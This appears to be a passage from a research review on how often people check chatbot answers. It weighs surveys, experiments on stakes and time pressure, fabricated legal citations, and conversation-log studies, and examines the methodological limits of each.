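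F-Secure's consumer survey doesn't separate private use from work use. About 40% of the users said they use chatbots for work, and about a third ask for personal advice on health, money or relationships. Such a mixture is normal. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center poll in which 38% of chatbot users had used one for work tasks and 25% for fun or entertainment. People in such samples may be averaging over work, private questions and idle curiosity when they say how often they check.

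In F-Secure's survey, 41.4% of people who use chatbots for many kinds of tasks said they rarely or never check the answers, compared with 25.8% of people who use them for only a few. F-Secure also asked whether people stop questioning an answer once it sounds right. Among those who use chatbots for many kinds of tasks, 59.7% said yes, compared with 28.6% of those who keep to low-stakes tasks. How often people use chatbots made less difference. Among weekly users, 44.1% said yes, compared with 58.1% of those who use chatbots several times a day.

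People who ask chatbots only unimportant questions say they are more careful than other users, even though they have the least to lose. This is weak evidence against the idea that people check more when the stakes are higher, because it compares different people rather than the same person's important and unimportant questions. Someone who distrusts chatbots will probably check their answers and also avoid asking them about anything serious.

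F-Secure suggests two explanations for the effect of broad use. One is that people who ask about recipes, code and symptoms in the same week may stop judging each subject separately and form a general feeling that the chatbot is fine. This would fit Sperber and colleagues' view that people often settle for an overall impression of how reliable a source is. The other is that people who never checked much may be happier to use chatbots for everything, partly because they don't notice when the answers are wrong. F-Secure acknowledges that it can't tell from its data which explanation is right. Following the same people as they start to use chatbots for more things would help, because they should check less over time if the first explanation is right and should have checked little from the beginning if the second is.

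F-Secure also says that people don't check more when a task is more sensitive, because what matters is how confident the answer sounds. Its published figures don't support this, as none compares how often people check medical or financial answers with how often they check casual ones. A third of respondents said they had trusted an answer because it sounded confident, but that doesn't show whether a confident tone persuades people as easily on sensitive topics as on casual ones.

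The users' reasons for not checking fit the checking rule fairly well. The most common was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), which makes a check unlikely to find the error, followed by feeling that the answer was already good enough (34.4%). Only 19.2% said that checking takes too long. F-Secure concludes that the problem is a lack of sources more than a lack of effort, but the two are hard to separate. Someone who says there's no reliable source for a question about tenancy law may mean that they found none in the first few search results. A company might therefore get its employees to check more by providing better sources, without making anyone more suspicious of chatbots.

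### Why the figures can't be ranked

Comparing these surveys may not reliably show where people are most careful, and the same caution applies to one more workplace survey. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports a survey of over 1,000 employed American adults by Resume Now, a company that offers an AI tool for writing résumés.

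| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | Verifying ChatGPT's output | 38% always, 51% selectively, 11% not at all |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Having relied on AI output at work without evaluating it | 34% never, 24% rarely, 42% more often |
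| Gillespie and colleagues | Students who use AI, same study | Having done so in their studies | 24% never, 76% at least rarely |
| Trade and Industry Development | Over 1,000 employed US adults | Reviewing AI output before using it | 35% rarely or only occasionally |
| F-Secure | Over 1,000 chatbot users, US and UK | Checking chatbot answers | 30% regularly, 35% only sometimes, 36% rarely or never |

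Whether people check more at work is unclear from the Resume Now and F-Secure surveys because their answer options differ. Resume Now found that 35% of workers review AI output "rarely or only occasionally". If "only occasionally" means the same as F-Secure's "only sometimes", the matching figure for chatbot users in general is 70%, which would mean people are far more careful at work. If it is closer to "rarely", the matching figure is 35.5%, which would mean there is no difference.

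A third comparison suggests the opposite, that people are much less careful at work. When F-Secure gave users a list of risky behaviours, 30.9% said they had relied on an answer without checking it, less than half the 66% of employees who told Gillespie and colleagues something similar. The same surveys can therefore support any answer to the question, depending on which figures are compared.

The 30.9% is also hard to reconcile with F-Secure's own finding that 35.5% of users rarely or never check, since most of those users must have relied on an unchecked answer at some point. The question format probably explains the low figure. People choosing from a list of risky behaviours may select only the ones that come to mind, while people who have to say how often they did one particular thing must think about it. The 35.5% is also ambiguous, because F-Secure describes it in one place as being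 about chatbot answers generally and in another as being about answers that sound confident.

People differ in what they call checking, so even an identical question would mean different things to different people. When F-Secure's users check an answer, 76.8% search online and 53.5% rely on their own knowledge, but one in five ask the same chatbot again, which may repeat the error.

Checking also has no obvious end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when they have finished creating something, but not when they have checked enough. One employee might say they verify a report after skimming it for anything strange, while another might open every source and still feel they haven't verified it. If workplaces have stricter ideas of what counts as checking, employees who check more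 could report checking less.

The samples differ as well. People who agree to fill in a survey about chatbot hallucinations may be unusually interested in them. Ryser and colleagues believe their results are representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, but this seems doubtful because they recruited through their own university and LinkedIn. In their survey, 89% said they verify at least sometimes, while in an index they cite from the consulting firm EY, only 27% of users in Germany verify AI-generated content. Differences in who answered and how the questions were worded could explain much of that gap.

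The German and Swiss survey also took place more than a year before F-Secure's, and chatbots improved a good deal in between. Better chatbots need less checking, so a lower rate of checking in 2026 would not by itself mean that private users are more careless than the students and employees surveyed in 2024.

People may also claim to check because they feel they should. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous, but still warn that employees may have underreported careless use. This bias can produce a difference between settings where none exists. Suppose half of people check in each setting. Everyone answers honestly about home, but one in five of those who don't check at work say they do. A survey would then find 60% checking at work and 50% at home. The bias can't be overwhelming, though, because two-thirds of employees admitted to relying on unevaluated output, and most of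 F-Secure's users admitted to checking less than regularly, even though nearly all of them said checking was their responsibility.

The organisations behind the surveys have interests of their own. KPMG, which advises companies on how to manage AI, helped pay for the study by Gillespie and colleagues, although the university team says it carried out the research independently. F-Secure sells protection against online threats, and its *Consumers Don’t Fully Trust AI* (2026) presents worries about AI as an opportunity for companies to offer customers AI-powered protection. These interests don't show that the figures are wrong, but they may affect which figures appear in headlines. For example, the same answers can be reported as "two-thirds have relied on AI without evaluating it" or as "a third never have, and a quarter rarely do", and the first version attracts more attention.

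People also can't report errors they never noticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 18% said they had not experienced hallucinations and 14% weren't sure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". If two people each receive 100 answers, five of them false, and one checks everything and finds four errors while the other checks nothing and finds none, the second will describe a more reliable chatbot. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 56% of employees said AI had led them to make mistakes at work, but this counts only mistakes that somebody discovered. Mistakes may be discovered more often at work than at home, because colleagues and customers complain. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF that ABC News also describes, 56% of regular users of chatbots for health information were confident they could tell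 true from false, but the poll didn't test whether they could.

None of these surveys compares how often the same person checks at work, in their studies and in private life. The closest evidence comes from a handful of participants in the German and Swiss survey, who said they check essays or work documents but not trivia. Their accounts suggest that one person can behave differently in different settings, which a comparison of employees with consumers cannot show. But essays and trivia questions differ in more than their setting. To find out whether the setting itself matters, researchers would have to ask each person about the same kind of answer in each setting, with similar stakes, such as a legal deadline for a client and one for their own tenancy. Conversation records could then show whether people question such answers as often as they say, at least when they do so in the chat.

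## Do higher stakes or time pressure change how many errors people catch?

People who ask chatbots about serious matters differ in other ways from people who don't, so surveys can't easily show whether higher stakes make people more careful. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random, but their results are mixed. In two sets of experiments, small payments for accuracy led people to rely on fewer false answers, although false answers still misled them more than half the time. In another experiment, people with more to lose relied more on wrong advice. Time pressure made people much less likely to replace a chatbot's wrong answer with the right one.

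### Ten cents at stake

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the chatbot in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, said it was a Fiat 500. To distinguish overreliance from sensible reliance on a chatbot that is usually right, the researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the chatbot was wrong almost every time.

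The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who were each asked six questions and could always say "I don't know". In the first two experiments, the answers had no consequences for participants. People without a chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. Among people who could ask the chatbot, the rates were 6% and 3%.

In Studies 2 to 4, the researchers added money and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, with or without the chatbot and with or without money at stake. People with money at stake gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for people without money at stake and the second is for people with it.

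| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice always on screen |
| Chatbot: correct answers | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Chatbot: "I don't know" | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| No chatbot: correct answers | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| No chatbot: "I don't know" | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

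Money made people ask the chatbot less often and get more answers right. In Study 2, money had no clear effect on how often they said "I don't know", perhaps because the researchers explained the payments only once, at the start. The researchers also asked people after each question how confident they were, which may have encouraged guessing. In Study 3, they dropped the confidence question and repeated the payment rule with every question, and "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with the chatbot.

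People may have scored better in Studies 2 and 3 because they asked for less advice and so saw fewer false answers. That can't explain the result in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically and money still doubled the share of correct answers. Counting correct and "I don't know" answers together, people avoided the chatbot's error on at least 8% of questions with nothing at stake and at least 21% with money at stake.

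People with money at stake probably relied more on their own memory of the film instead of looking up the answer. The experiments ran online, so people could have looked elsewhere, and the researchers didn't record whether they did. But if the money had led many people to use a search engine, people without a chatbot should have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 they didn't.

The researchers predicted that having a chatbot would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but they found no sign of this interaction in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, money raised these answers by about 9 percentage points without the chatbot and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .506). This conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points, though. In relative terms, money had a larger effect with the chatbot, where these answers rose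 fourfold (from 2% to 8%), than without it, where they rose by less than a third (from 32% to 41%).

Having the chatbot affected people's results far more than having money at stake. In Study 3, people with both got about 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, a loss of 36 cents over six questions. People without the chatbot lost about 3 cents, and anyone could have avoided a loss by answering "I don't know" all six times. Yet in Study 2, people with the chatbot and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If those ratings were sincere, they expected to gain by answering. They mainly misjudged how likely the chatbot was to be wrong, and a larger penalty doesn't directly correct that.

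These experiments can't show whether money made people better at telling false answers from true ones, because the chatbot gave almost no true answers, and someone who distrusted every answer would have done very well.

### Reasoning puzzles against the clock

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in which the chatbot was sometimes right. The experiments used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

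Each person got seven puzzles, in most cases with a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People could catch these errors by working out the puzzles themselves, without another source.

In Study 1, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

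Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. Everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot, and 32.6% of people with the time limit solved it, compared with 46.9% of those without. The time limit didn't make people use the chatbot more. People with the limit opened it on 49.9% of the other puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without.

People who asked the chatbot for an answer followed wrong ones about as often under time pressure (72.3%) as without a time limit (74.6%). But hurried people rejected 32.6% of the chatbot's right answers and 27.7% of its wrong ones, so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart. Some of these rejections may be puzzles that people ran out of time to answer, which the researchers counted as incorrect.

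Time pressure most clearly affected what people did when they didn't follow the chatbot. When hurried people consulted it and got a wrong answer, they rejected the answer and solved the puzzle themselves only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people who weren't in a hurry. Another 13.8% of the time, they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. They followed it in the remaining 80% of cases, more than the 72.3% above, so it's uncertain whether time pressure makes people accept more false answers, though it does seem to make them less likely to find the right one.

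### Money and feedback together

In Study 3, which had 450 participants, Shaw and Nave gave some people $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither the payments nor the feedback.

Because the chatbot also gave right answers, we can estimate whether people became better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. In the table, a hit is rejecting a wrong answer and a false alarm is rejecting a right one.

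| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criterion, c | 1.0 | 0.8 |

People got much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) and became only slightly more inclined to reject answers overall (criterion). These estimates are rough because they pool everyone's answers and leave out puzzles on which people didn't open the chatbot. But greater suspicion alone would have made people reject more right answers, and they rejected fewer.

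A likely reason is that they worked harder on the puzzles. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, 64.2% of people with payments and feedback got the right answer, compared with 42.4% of the others. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will notice that the chatbot's answer of 10 cents is wrong, and will also recognise a right answer.

The same people got both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment which one made the difference. The money may have made them try harder, but seeing "incorrect" on the screen may have done that too. People also learn from feedback how often the chatbot is wrong, which users normally don't know. Outside the laboratory, people often have a lot at stake and get no feedback until much later, if at all. For example, a tenant who misreads a notice period may find out only when the landlord objects.

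Even with both payments and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot.

### More to lose, more overreliance

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, got a different result. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in "Blockies", virtual creatures made of eight blocks. A creature had the disease if its X-ray showed at least two symptoms from a list. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, provided diagnoses without any conversation. People first diagnosed 40 X-rays on their own, then saw the same X-rays in a different order with the classifier's advice, which was wrong on 12 of them.

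The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of up to £1.50, which would shrink if they got fewer than 75% of the diagnoses right. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. They expected up to £4.50, which would shrink if they got fewer than 90% right, and a warning on the screen reminded them of this. In the end, Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50.

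The raised-stakes group took longer to make diagnoses when they had the classifier's advice, but they weren't more accurate. They also made more errors when the classifier was wrong. Johnson had predicted that they would be more accurate and rely less on wrong advice.

Copying the classifier every time would have been a bad strategy for the raised-stakes group. The classifier was right on 70% of the X-rays, a score that would have earned part of the low-stakes bonus and none of the larger one. But the participants didn't know its accuracy, and its first six recommendations were always correct, which may have made it look more reliable than it was.

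The evidence for this effect is thin. After exclusions, only 52 people remained, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes. In a sample that small, the reported difference in overreliance (r = 0.27) is only just statistically significant. When people had been right on their own and then got wrong advice, the typical person kept the right diagnosis 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with raised stakes, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .054). Johnson also reports a significant difference in decision time, but an effect of the stated size (d = 0.44) normally wouldn't be significant with so few people.

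It's also unclear whether the bonuses and warnings changed how people felt about the task. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5. People in the low-stakes group may already have been taking the task as seriously as they could.

In Johnson's study, when stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the classifier disagreed. One standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds (an odds ratio of 3.09). Raising the stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, bringing it to almost exactly 1, so extra time seems to have made no difference when stakes were raised. Johnson concludes that under raised stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, which is a stronger claim than the published estimates support. Johnson also didn't control how long people took, and they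 may have spent more time on the X-rays they found confusing.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why higher stakes helped in some and not in others.

| | Film questions | Puzzles with payment and feedback | Invented creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice | Nearly all | About half | 30% |
| How to check without outside help | Remember the film | Work out the puzzle | Compare the X-ray with the list of symptoms |
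| Money | Gain or lose $0.10 per answer | $0.20 and a lottery entry per right answer | Up to £1.50 or £4.50 for the whole task |
| Feedback on each answer | No | Yes | Only during practice |
| Reliance on wrong advice when stakes rose | Fell somewhat | Fell a lot | Rose |

Whether higher stakes help probably depends a good deal on how people can check the answer. Anyone willing to spend a minute on a puzzle has a fair chance of solving it, but effort won't help someone remember a car they never noticed. For the film questions, money could make people more willing to trust a vague memory or admit ignorance, but it couldn't give them the answer. Under the checking rule, higher stakes make a check more worthwhile but no more likely to find the error.

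This doesn't fully explain Johnson's result, because participants could compare each X-ray with the tutorial. Johnson suggests that the creatures were hard to judge and that people under pressure doubted themselves, so they relied more on the classifier. If so, higher stakes may help people catch errors when they can become sure of their own answer, but make them miss more when they can't. The experiment didn't test this directly.

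The share of wrong advice may also have affected the results. When nearly all the advice is wrong, people who rely on it less do better. In Johnson's experiment most of the advice was right, and people in the high-stakes group seem to have followed the classifier slightly more, whether it was right or wrong. When it gave the right diagnosis, they typically corrected 67% of their own errors, compared with 61% in the low-stakes group, though this difference could easily be chance. It looks more like they became readier to accept advice than less able to judge it.

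The size of the stakes can't explain the opposite results, because £4.50 spread over 40 diagnoses is about 11 pence each, close to what people could win or lose on a film question. But all these amounts are small, and the experiments don't show how people behave when they might lose a job or a home.

Reminding people of a payment may matter as much as its size. In the film experiments, "I don't know" answers rose clearly only once the researchers repeated the payment rule with each question. People may need to think about the stakes while they read an answer, which fits the view that high stakes change behaviour by making people check more carefully. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers dropped the confidence question at the same time, which could also explain the rise.

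A trial that began in August 2026 should provide more evidence on how the size of a penalty affects people. The registration for *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a plan for 400 people to count objects in pictures, earning $0.25 for each correct answer and losing $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one, depending on their group. The AI's advice is right two-thirds of the time, and the researchers record separately whether people look at it and whether they use it. Even at the highest penalty, following the advice earns about 4 cents per picture on average. People who reject more of the advice because they fear the penalty could therefore catch more errors but earn less.

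### Answering to another person

At work, mistakes often matter because people will have to justify what they did to someone else, which a cash penalty doesn't require. Psychologists call this accountability. Most of the relevant experiments date from the 1990s and concern automated aids in aircraft cockpits. The researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own watchfulness. It can lead people to miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

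Earlier research had shown that accountability reduces many errors of judgement. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, that tested whether accountability also makes people verify automated aids. Both groups flew simulated flights.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already answer to employers and regulators. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

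Marcoccia and colleagues summarize a more encouraging study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick from 2000, in which people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they were accountable for accuracy. Accountability may therefore work better when it is specifically for accuracy and when people don't already feel accountable.

It's uncertain how far these findings apply to chatbots. A pilot can compare an alert with nearby instruments, while a chatbot user may have to find a source. An employee might also be less careful with a memo if they expect a manager to review it and catch any mistakes.

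Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered a plan to separate three parts of accountability: who takes the blame for an error, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Their experiments measure how far people move their forecasts towards an algorithm's advice and how accurate the forecasts are. Knowing which part matters would help a company that wants its employees to check more decide whether to make them liable for errors or review their work.

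### Invented cases in court

People can miss chatbot errors even when the stakes are much higher than a few cents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that don't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, which would have made checking harder. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion.

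The lawyers stood by the citations even after the other side and the court questioned them, and they submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and referred to their "conscious avoidance", which suggests that the problem wasn't only a failure to notice. Someone who suspects an answer is false may have a reason not to find out, especially after vouching for it in public, so higher stakes could make people less willing to check.

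Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026, and by late November he had identified 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These people may have their home or livelihood at stake, so the cases show that having a lot to lose doesn't guarantee that someone will check, even when they only need to search for a case by name.

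They don't show how often people fail to check, or that high stakes have no effect. To know how often users miss invented citations, we would need this fraction:

share missed = invented citations that users filed ÷ invented citations that chatbots gave them

The database can't show how often users miss invented citations, because it records only some of the misses and nobody knows how many drafts contained invented citations in the first place. It leaves out invented citations that no court noticed, and with a few exceptions it includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. A lawyer who spots an invented case and deletes it leaves no public record. Suppose courts identify 400 filings with invented citations in three months. Users missed the citations in 40% of drafts if chatbots put them in 1,000 drafts, but in only 1% if chatbots put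 them in 40,000.

Even the number of court filings people write with AI is hard to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

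For the same reason, we can't tell from these records whether lawyers are more careful than other people. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally counts 64% of a hundred British entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers, though some entries are only suspected AI errors. If unrepresented parties had filed 6,400 documents with AI's help and lawyers 1,800, both groups would have an error rate of 1%. If lawyers had filed 18,000, their rate would be 0.1%. Lee warns that the figures don't show how the groups' error rates compare.

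Trends are also hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, people could be checking no more than before and receiving fewer invented citations. But models haven't improved steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations at a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Lawyers may also have become more careful after reading about colleagues' fines, and Charlotin may yet find more cases from recent months.

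Researchers can calculate a fabrication rate when they have the genuine citations as well as the fabricated ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found that about 0.14% of the references, or one in 700, were fabricated. The first version of the study reported 17% because the researchers made errors in extracting and classifying the citations. The corrected figure doesn't show how often authors miss a fabricated reference, since nobody knows how many they removed before publication.

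## Does it matter what the user is trying to do?

People who use an answer to get something done may generally be less likely to notice that it's false than people whose task is to judge it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the side trying to finish a brief didn't question the invented cases in it, but the side looking for faults in the brief did. Their goals may not explain this difference, since the two sides also had different things to lose and may not have had the same access to case law.

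The evidence that users' goals matter is indirect. Records of real conversations show that users question answers more often in some kinds of tasks than in others. In one experiment, everyone who got a wrong answer while choosing a car relied on it. In another, office staff left most false suggestions out of what they wrote. Neither experiment gave the same answer to people with different goals.

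### Judging an answer and using it

Someone using a chatbot's answer to do something, such as decide which car to buy, may never consider whether the answer is true. Blanchard and colleagues note that people who consult an organization's chatbot are usually trying to complete a task, not to evaluate what the chatbot tells them. In many experiments, however, participants see an answer and rate its accuracy, so they have to consider whether it is true.

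Asking for a rating may make people look better at catching errors than they are in daily life. If truth-default theory is right, a rating scale makes people wonder about answers that they would otherwise have taken for granted. Suppose that a is the share of false answers that make a user wonder, and b is the share of those that the user then recognises as false:

share of false answers detected = a × b

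An experiment that asks for ratings makes people wonder about every answer, so a is 1. If b is 0.8, people in the experiment will detect 80% of false answers. If only 30% of false answers make people wonder in daily life, they will detect 24%. The true figure could be a little higher, because the answers that make people wonder probably have the most obvious errors, but it can't be more than 30%.

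Researchers may also raise b by putting evidence next to the answer, since users normally have to find that evidence themselves. Experiments can also lower b, because participants often get questions they know and care little about, while ordinary users ask about their own work and may find out that a piece of code is wrong when it crashes.

People can defer to AI even when their only task is to judge whether an answer is true. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three kinds of information given to people checking AI-generated answers: a PDF document, passages retrieved from a source, and an explanation written by a language model. The passages and explanations made people faster without making them less accurate overall. But people who got explanations missed more errors, and they seem to have accepted more answers in general.

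If people given explanations missed more errors but were just as accurate overall, they must have wrongly rejected fewer true answers. In signal detection terms, the explanations changed people's criterion (how readily they accepted an answer) more than their sensitivity (how well they told true answers from false ones). The explanations also seem to have increased trust in the AI that wrote the answers, although people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other two kinds of support. For longer answers, such as lists and summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with either shortcut than with the PDF.

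### Which answers users question

Conversation records avoid the problem of prompting because nobody asks the users to judge anything. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 English conversations. Some of the conversations came from ShareChat, a collection that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public. The others came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations with researchers.

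A language model sorted the users' messages into categories. Suppose a chatbot says that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday.

- A user who asks where the notice says that is checking, which means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer.
- A user who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging, which means disputing the answer or correcting it. The user's correction doesn't have to be right.
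- A user who goes on to ask which form to fill in is accepting, which means carrying on without visibly questioning the answer.

Biswas and Lin set aside about a quarter of the pairs, in which the answer contained nothing to check or the user's message didn't engage with it. In the rest, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

This figure is approximate because the language model made labelling mistakes. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. The true share of answers that users questioned could be as low as about 26% if none of the wrongly labelled acceptances were really checks or challenges, or close to 40% if all of them were.

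The 28.7% is a share of answers, so it measures something different from F-Secure's similar finding that 29.9% of chatbot users regularly check answers. Both figures would be about 30% if 30% of people questioned every answer and the others questioned none, or if everyone questioned three answers in ten and 30% of people called that "regularly".

Conversation records show a moderate link between what users are trying to do and how often they question a chatbot's answers. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations, each with at least five answers that users could have questioned. They ranked the conversations by the share of these answers that users did question, and called the top tenth "scrutiny-heavy". Users questioned at least 71% of the answers in each of these conversations. If the topic made no difference, about 10% of the conversations on each topic would be scrutiny-heavy. The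 actual figures were 14.0% for technical help, 12.4% for seeking information and 5.2% for writing.

Users' goals could explain these differences. Someone trying to repair a computer soon learns whether the advice works, and someone looking up a fact needs it to be right. Someone drafting a birthday speech may care mostly about how it sounds. But the topics also differ in how often chatbots get things wrong, how much users know and who asks about them, and the percentages don't account for any of this. Biswas and Lin also classified each conversation by its first message, so one that began with a letter and moved on to tax law would count as writing.

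The task also affected how users responded to hedging. In technical help, the ratio of checks to challenges was 26% higher after hedged answers than after unhedged ones, with other features of the exchange held constant. In information seeking, hedging made no difference to the ratio. A person repairing a computer may respond to "this might be the driver" by asking for more details, but "it might be 1415" is less useful to someone who wants a date.

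Biswas and Lin then tested how well they could predict whether a user would accept, check or challenge an answer, using AUC, a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the answer, such as links, hedges and disclaimers, scored 0.551, while those based on the topic, the user's intent and the position in the conversation scored 0.592. The user's purpose therefore seems to predict their response better than the answer's wording does, but neither predicts it well. Combining all of these features with the answer's length and the model that wrote it raised the score to only 0.621. Much of what makes people question an answer, perhaps including the stakes and their own knowledge, isn't in the data.

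Users who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than users who had just accepted one. Most of this gap disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared answers within the same conversation, with estimates ranging from −2.9 to +7.6 points depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Some conversations contain more questioning throughout, whether because of the user, the task or a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong, so the 25.5-point gap doesn't show that noticing a problem makes people more vigilant.

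### What the records leave out

The conversation records don't show what users did outside the chat. A user who looks up the agency's notice, finds that the deadline is Friday and then asks about the form counts as accepting the answer, just like a user who never thought of looking. In F-Secure's survey, about three-quarters of people who check answers said they search online, so many checks probably don't appear in the conversation records.

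We also can't tell from the records whether the answers were false, because Biswas and Lin didn't fact-check them. A user who questions 28.7% of answers could be catching every error or questioning only true ones. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a version of the newer GPT-4o. If users mainly questioned false answers, we would expect them to question the better model less often, unless people gave it harder tasks.

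Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that got no reply. Someone who asks one trivia question and leaves isn't in the data, whether or not they believed the answer. The people who share their conversations may also be unusual. Some may share a conversation because the chatbot made a strange mistake, which could help explain why users questioned 30.3% of answers in ShareChat but 25.2% in WildChat.

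### Making something with Claude

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, found that users questioned the chatbot less when they had it produce something. For its AI Fluency Index, the company used a language model to check 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviors it regards as signs of skilled use. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

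| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Made their goal clear | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result over several messages | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

In a sample this large, differences of three or four conversations in every hundred are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small.

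The differences don't seem to be due to people who make things paying less attention. Across the whole sample, conversations in which users refined the result were 5.6 times as likely as other conversations to include a question about Claude's reasoning. Users who had Claude make something refined the result more often than others, so we would expect them to question its reasoning more often too, but they questioned it less.

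Anthropic suggests that users may not question a polished product because it looks finished. It also gives two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in these conversations, for example when someone is designing the look of a web page. Users may also test the product outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

The extra refining fits the last explanation quite well. Someone who runs a program, sees it crash and asks Claude to fix it has found an error by testing, but may never have asked Claude to explain its reasoning. Testing works better for code than for documents, because a program with a serious mistake often fails when someone runs it, but opening a report doesn't reveal that one of its figures is invented.

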